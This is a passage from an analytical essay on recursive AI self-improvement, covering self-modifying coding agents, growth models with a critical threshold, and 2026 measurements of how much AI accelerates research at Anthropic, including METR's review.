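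In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that makes improvements and can rewrite both parts. The improving part starts with only the instruction to modify any part of the code.

The extra freedom brought no visible advantage in coding. After 80 rounds, the hyperagent's score on the full Polyglot benchmark had risen from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The hyperagent was more useful for other kinds of work. After 100 rounds, its predictions of whether AI conferences had accepted a paper were correct 71% of the time, compared with 63% for a human-designed agent. On a test of setting training goals for a simulated four-legged robot, its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the standard goal's 0.348.

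The hyperagent's starting score of zero for judging papers exaggerates its improvement. The first agent failed because it didn't answer in the required format, so some of the early progress was only learning to use that format. When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions by hand for each task, it scored 59% on papers and 0.348 on the robot test. The hyperagent scored higher on both, but the differences could be due to chance.

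The most informative experiment in *Hyperagents* measured skill at improving agents separately from skill at doing a task. The team took hyperagents that had practised on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept fixed the part of each hyperagent that makes improvements, let it produce new grading agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the score rose.

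| What the new run inherited | Typical gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that does the task | 10 points |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

The inherited improver accounts for almost the whole gain, so these systems learned something general about how to improve an agent. For example, one hyperagent, without being told to build a memory, wrote code to record every version's score and kept notes about what had gone wrong. In one note, it wrote that version 55 judged papers too harshly and version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining their strengths. Part of the 62 points may again come from fixing the format of answers, since the format was also why the graders started at zero.

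The advantage mostly disappeared in a longer run. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier practice reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. If each improvement had made the next one easier without limit, the gap should have widened.

### Whether the gains level off

A limit on the score makes some slowing inevitable. Suppose an agent starts at 20% and no change within its reach would take it above 60%. All its future gains together can't exceed 40 points, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, state this as a formula, in which η_t is the gain in round t, V₀ the starting quality and B the ceiling:

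η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

Gains can stay above some fixed size only if the ceiling keeps rising. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a harness can expand what an agent can do even if its model never changes. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one change in isolation, then use it to check repairs it previously couldn't test. But they assume that every fixed model has a final ceiling that no harness can raise.

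The paper does not include the experiment that would test this idea. In one experiment it does include, agents made four rounds of repairs on 55 software problems, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. The problems still unsolved at each stage were also harder, so the result doesn't show why the gains shrank. In 401 real development sessions, code changes also became smaller over time, but programmers who worked before AI tools showed the same pattern.

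Running more copies of an agent may not let them solve harder problems. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents that used models from one family on the same 55 problems. There were some problems that no agent solved, and 23 that more than half failed to solve. A vote among the agents would have given the wrong answer on those 23. This affects plans to speed up integration with thousands of copies of one AI, because the copies may all get stuck at the same interface.

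A cited result from Xue and Yang is closer to the threshold in the criticality argument. A strong model that designed its own improvement process beat processes with fixed stages, but a medium model doing the same did worse than the fixed process. Giving a system control of its own improvement may therefore help only when its model is good enough. Results from two levels of model can't show how sharp such a threshold is, or whether improvement becomes self-sustaining above it.

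The searches were too short to show whether runaway improvement is possible. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench experiment, progress levelled off early when the starting agent made all the changes, while the full system kept improving for longer. Its developers say it is an open question whether the gains would continue after 80 rounds. SWE-bench scores also cannot exceed 100%, so the benchmark couldn't record runaway improvement.

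### Better scores or better improvers

The experiments give some evidence that these loops improve their own ability to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. The improved agents were therefore less likely to produce agents that had lost this ability, which is a more direct sign of skill at self-modification than a benchmark score. The inherited improvers in *Hyperagents* are stronger evidence, because they were used on a task that differed from their earlier ones.

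Benchmark gains allow a crude estimate of the effect's size. On SWE-bench, the score rose 19 points when the starting agent made all the changes and 30 points when the system improved itself. If the extra 11 points are the later generations of a chain that the first 19 started, then 1/(1 − k) = 30/19, and k is about 0.37. On the Polyglot subset, the gains were 14 and 24 points, which gives a k of about 0.42. Both values are below 1, so the loop would add to the progress from an outside push but die out without one. These numbers are only illustrations, because points on a benchmark are not equal steps, each search was short, and self-improvement cost more than twice as much on SWE-bench.

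*Hyperagents* states a similar conclusion, that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. It reports that in the main experiments the system could not edit the underlying model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents, though a preliminary experiment let it edit that last rule. The forum procedure would eventually let the search work on its own design, but people would still have to supply the tests and the score.

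The speed of the Darwin Gödel Machine best supports the bootstrapping claim. It produced a new version about every four hours, and it organised tools, memory and repeated attempts without a programmer choosing the changes. AI can already do this part of integration cheaply when the model is trained and a computer can score the result.

Its developers left retraining the model to future work because of the computing it would need. The training requirements calculated above would apply to each retraining. If every round included three months of training, 80 consecutive rounds would take 20 years. Developers could shorten this by retraining only occasionally and changing the harness in between, but most rounds would then again be limited by what a fixed model can do.

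## How far AI speeds up AI research at the laboratories

The programs in the previous section rewrote the software around a model but did not change the model. AI companies also build new models, and they now use AI for much of that work. If AI makes the whole process many times faster, it is more plausible that current AI could compress a decade of integration into months. Several measurements from 2026 bear on this. They cover the amount of code, the amount of research, and what the models can do, which can grow at very different rates.

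### Work that stays at its old speed

The earlier estimates of how much of the commenter's decade would remain assumed that AI does its share of the work instantly. If AI instead makes 80% of the work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 years instead of eight, and the total is 2.8 years. If a tenfold speedup applies to only half of the work, the total is 5.5 years. The remaining work limits the overall speedup, which programmers call Amdahl's law.

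| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total if that share goes 10 times faster | Total if it goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 95% | 17 months | 7 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 5 weeks |

Ten years of work would still take a year if AI made all of it ten times faster, so finishing in six months would require a larger speed-up. To meet that deadline, at most 5% of the work could stay at its old speed, even if AI's share took no time.

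Anthropic has already met this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If writing code had taken half an engineer's time (an invented figure), writing it eight times faster would make the whole job only about 1.8 times faster.

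However, the share of the work that AI does not speed up can shrink. A company can have AI review code too, or it can review less code and accept more mistakes. Amdahl's law gives the maximum overall speedup for a fixed share, and each better model may change that share.

### A growth model with a threshold

The table also treats AI's speed as fixed, although faster research should produce better AI, which should speed up research again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let S be the quality of AI software, so that S doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing. The model gives the rate of improvement as

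dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β)

L is research effort, and λ is the return to that effort. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort produces discoveries twice as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of S divides its growth rate by 2^β.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets the same chips do more research. L then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before if λ − β is +0.1, and about 7% more if it is −0.1.

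The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 22 months | 13.9 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| +0.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| +0.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| +1 | 17 hours | 2 years |

In the equation, any value above zero eventually makes S infinite. Real software has limits, so the early doublings matter more. At +0.1, AI research would be past the threshold, but the first ten doublings would still take seven and a half years, so crossing the threshold is not enough for a fast takeoff.

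A λ − β of zero resembles a multiplication factor, k, of 1, since both mark the point where each round of progress is just enough to sustain the next. But the chain reaction in a pile below critical dies out without a source of neutrons, while fully automated research below its threshold would continue, with each doubling taking longer than the last. Above the threshold, a pile's doubling time stays constant, while the software's keeps shrinking. The software model also has no generation time, because every improvement in it helps research at once.

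Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay. To calculate his "reproduction number", he takes how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity, counts only the part that survives testing and development, and divides it by the rate at which progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The length of the cycle limits how fast they can grow, however much research the company does, just as the time between generations limits the speed of a chain reaction.

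In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff or chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company can therefore improve its AI very quickly while below the threshold, or cross the threshold without any visible change at first. Several companies can also cross it together. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither would sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which a measurement taken inside one company would not show.

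### Davidson's models and the returns to research

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought Research, has developed several of the models in this debate, including an early formal model of takeoff in 2023 that centred on computing power. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the scenario he studies, in which a company has AI as good as a top human researcher and runs thousands or millions of copies. Davidson thinks the number of top human researchers driving the biggest innovations today may be only in the "double digits". Research effort would therefore jump when AI took over, before any feedback began.

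Transformer cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. It also reports that Davidson's estimates suggest capabilities could increase by up to a thousandfold within a year. If we read that as ten doublings of S, the first would have to take about six months when λ − β is +1, or seven weeks when it is +0.1. The scenario therefore requires either very high returns to research or a very large jump at the start.

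A 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors connects several feedback loops, including one in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use it to show that the loops add up, so together they can sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. They expect the loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop.

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either number separately. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio above 1 means λ − β is positive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.

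Other published figures for efficiency lead to different answers. The right-hand column keeps their assumption that effort triples each year.

| Estimate of yearly progress in software efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
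| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

These estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of development. They fall on both sides of the threshold, so we can't yet tell from past data whether fully automated research would accelerate. The figure for effort may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same software progress implies a lower return.

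### How strong the feedback is now

People still do part of the research, so a calculation for today's companies must also include how much a better model adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that a tripling of software efficiency corresponds to about seven ECI points. If λ/β is 1, research effort must triple for the next tripling of efficiency to take the same time, so the seven-point gain must be enough to triple research effort. They put the threshold at roughly 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made research 15% more productive.

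The paper bases its estimate of the actual effect on a 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, in which researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. It assumes no clear benefit in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration alone, though it appears to be strengthening.

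The survey figure is probably too high. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected to its use of a similar survey. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people have trouble accurately reporting their own productivity. In a 2025 study of experienced programmers, AI tools actually made the participants slower.

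Other uncertainties could move the result the other way. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If Claude had added nothing over the first eight points and a factor of four over the last eight, the recent figure would be above 17%. The threshold also depends on the return to research. With a λ/β of 2.1, the highest value in the table above, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% effect would be enough to cross it. In a July note from METR (2026), two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

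In September, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it falls short by a factor of less than two. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

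### The dispute over computing for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test a new idea. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of released models used only 10%. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing and the chips are already fully used, ten times as many researchers will produce nothing extra. If research output grows with the square root of the product of labour and computing, ten times the labour with the same computing gives about 3.2 times the output. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early or test ideas on smaller models. More efficient software also lets the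 same chips run more experiments, as long as the experiments don't have to grow with the largest models.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company randomly assigns its teams different amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

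Computing could also limit acceleration if some software improvements help only when a company trains on more chips. Automated researchers with a fixed supply would then eventually run out of useful discoveries. This possibility fits a 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach, which found that software progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper suggests that researchers may instead have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work without extra computing.

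Data and politics could also slow progress. Beren Millidge argues that most software progress comes from better training data, which AI may or may not be able to supply. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. Much of what the companies have released is about how much their staff use AI. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart of the daily cost of coding agents for the median researcher. It rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model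 later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure what OpenAI discovered.

Evidence about research itself is mixed. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours on problems where the goal is to make a program faster or better by a clear measure, but they still do badly on complex debugging. Anthropic compared its models with researchers on choosing what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time.

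METR tested whether AI agents could speed up a program that trains a small language model called NanoGPT. Volunteers have long competed to make this training faster. According to The Decoder, people had made it 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took them roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to continue from a record set in March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would have paid for a further speedup of about 4%, but the agents made only small contributions.

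*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains such results by comparing AI to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can easily clear the low branches, but adding more robots of the same kind doesn't help to reach the higher apples. A new AI model may reach further and start another burst of progress. To an outside observer, the start of a burst would look much like the start of a takeoff.

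Bursts can also end because AI has improved only one part of a system. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model. If AI cut the computing for one of them to almost nothing, training would become about twice as efficient, and improving that process further would save almost nothing more. A commenter's integration project would face the same limit if AI quickly perfected the software but not the robot data.

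### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The measure, called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI has no part in the work at level 0, and that at level 3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no person.

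Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* describes how Anthropic produced the index. In July researchers sampled 20% of the work each week, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. A comparison with the tasks of January 2026 showed no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people. If staff had moved to new work that AI couldn't do, a fixed list of old tasks would have exaggerated how much of the research AI had taken over.

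The ratings are less reliable than a count of tasks might suggest, partly because Claude helped to judge its own share of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The scale also doesn't measure speed. An agent that leads a task could take as long as a person would have, or finish in minutes but leave a supervisor with a day of checking.

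Even if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest stayed at its old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. The commenter's decade would become 7.4 years, which is far from a fast takeoff. The work at level 3 is presumably faster too, but the index gives no figure for it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold, which is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It then gave METR unusual access to check.

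METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day, METR published a second report, on the speed-up itself, which Rodriguez summarises in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. Its best guess was that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research.

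METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three internal ones that were better than any the public had seen. The line became about twice as steep around October 2025. According to Rodriguez, more computing power did not cause the change. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted so long.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. An unusually large new model could cause such a jump without any feedback. This explanation is less likely because the newer internal models stay on the steeper line.

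Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Accepting the 80% figure in particular therefore requires trusting METR's judgement.

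That judgement surprised people who were already worried about AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. About six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025.

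The headline figure also needs careful interpretation. If Anthropic's progress rose from one unit a year to two, and AI supplied 80% of the extra unit, Anthropic would have made 1.2 units without the additional AI help. On that reading, the additional help made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

| Measure of the speed-up | Figure |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times |
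| Anthropic researchers' estimates of their own productivity | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimates of theirs, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Growth in measured capability at Anthropic | About 2 times |
| The part of that growth due to more use of AI | About 1.7 times |

Anthropic's figures are smaller for measures closer to capability, as expected from Amdahl's law. This pattern is only rough because the periods and methods differ. But treating the eightfold rise in code as the speed of AI progress would overestimate that speed by a factor of about four.

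METR's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues considered what would happen if the number of staff and chips stopped growing, whereas Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period METR studied. A company can double its pace with AI's help and still depend on adding computing power. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

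### Benchmarks and real work

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Naam returned to the subject with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that this measure overstates what AI can do at work, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones and a computer can score them. He cites internal records from OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than two influential kinds of forecast implied.

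This is direct evidence about research work, unlike a benchmark score, and it counts against expecting a takeoff from benchmark trends alone. But Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released equally detailed figures, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. Both could be right if the two companies differ, or if benchmark ability is growing much faster than usefulness in messy work. Cunningham and colleagues model the second case by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve software, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate without faster progress in the broad ones that a general system needs, so it might not bring such a system much closer.

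Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious about a related question. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the combined growth of computing and software efficiency would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of past predictions) gave 8%. These forecasts predate the period in which METR found the speed-up.

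*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular measures that would improve this evidence, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That share would probably rise if a company could replace researchers with computing.

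If integration sped up as much as Anthropic's measured progress has, the commenter's ten years would become five, or about three years and four months at the top of METR's range. Finishing in six months would require an average speed-up of 20 times. Even if the speed started at twice the old rate and doubled every year, a decade of work would still take about two years and two months.

Those figures are also based on the assumption that AI helps as much with cameras, grippers and trials in people's homes as it does with software. None of the 2026 measurements tests this. Anthropic's index covers the work of building AI models, and the benchmarks behind the ECI give little information about how long a team would need to make a robot dependable.
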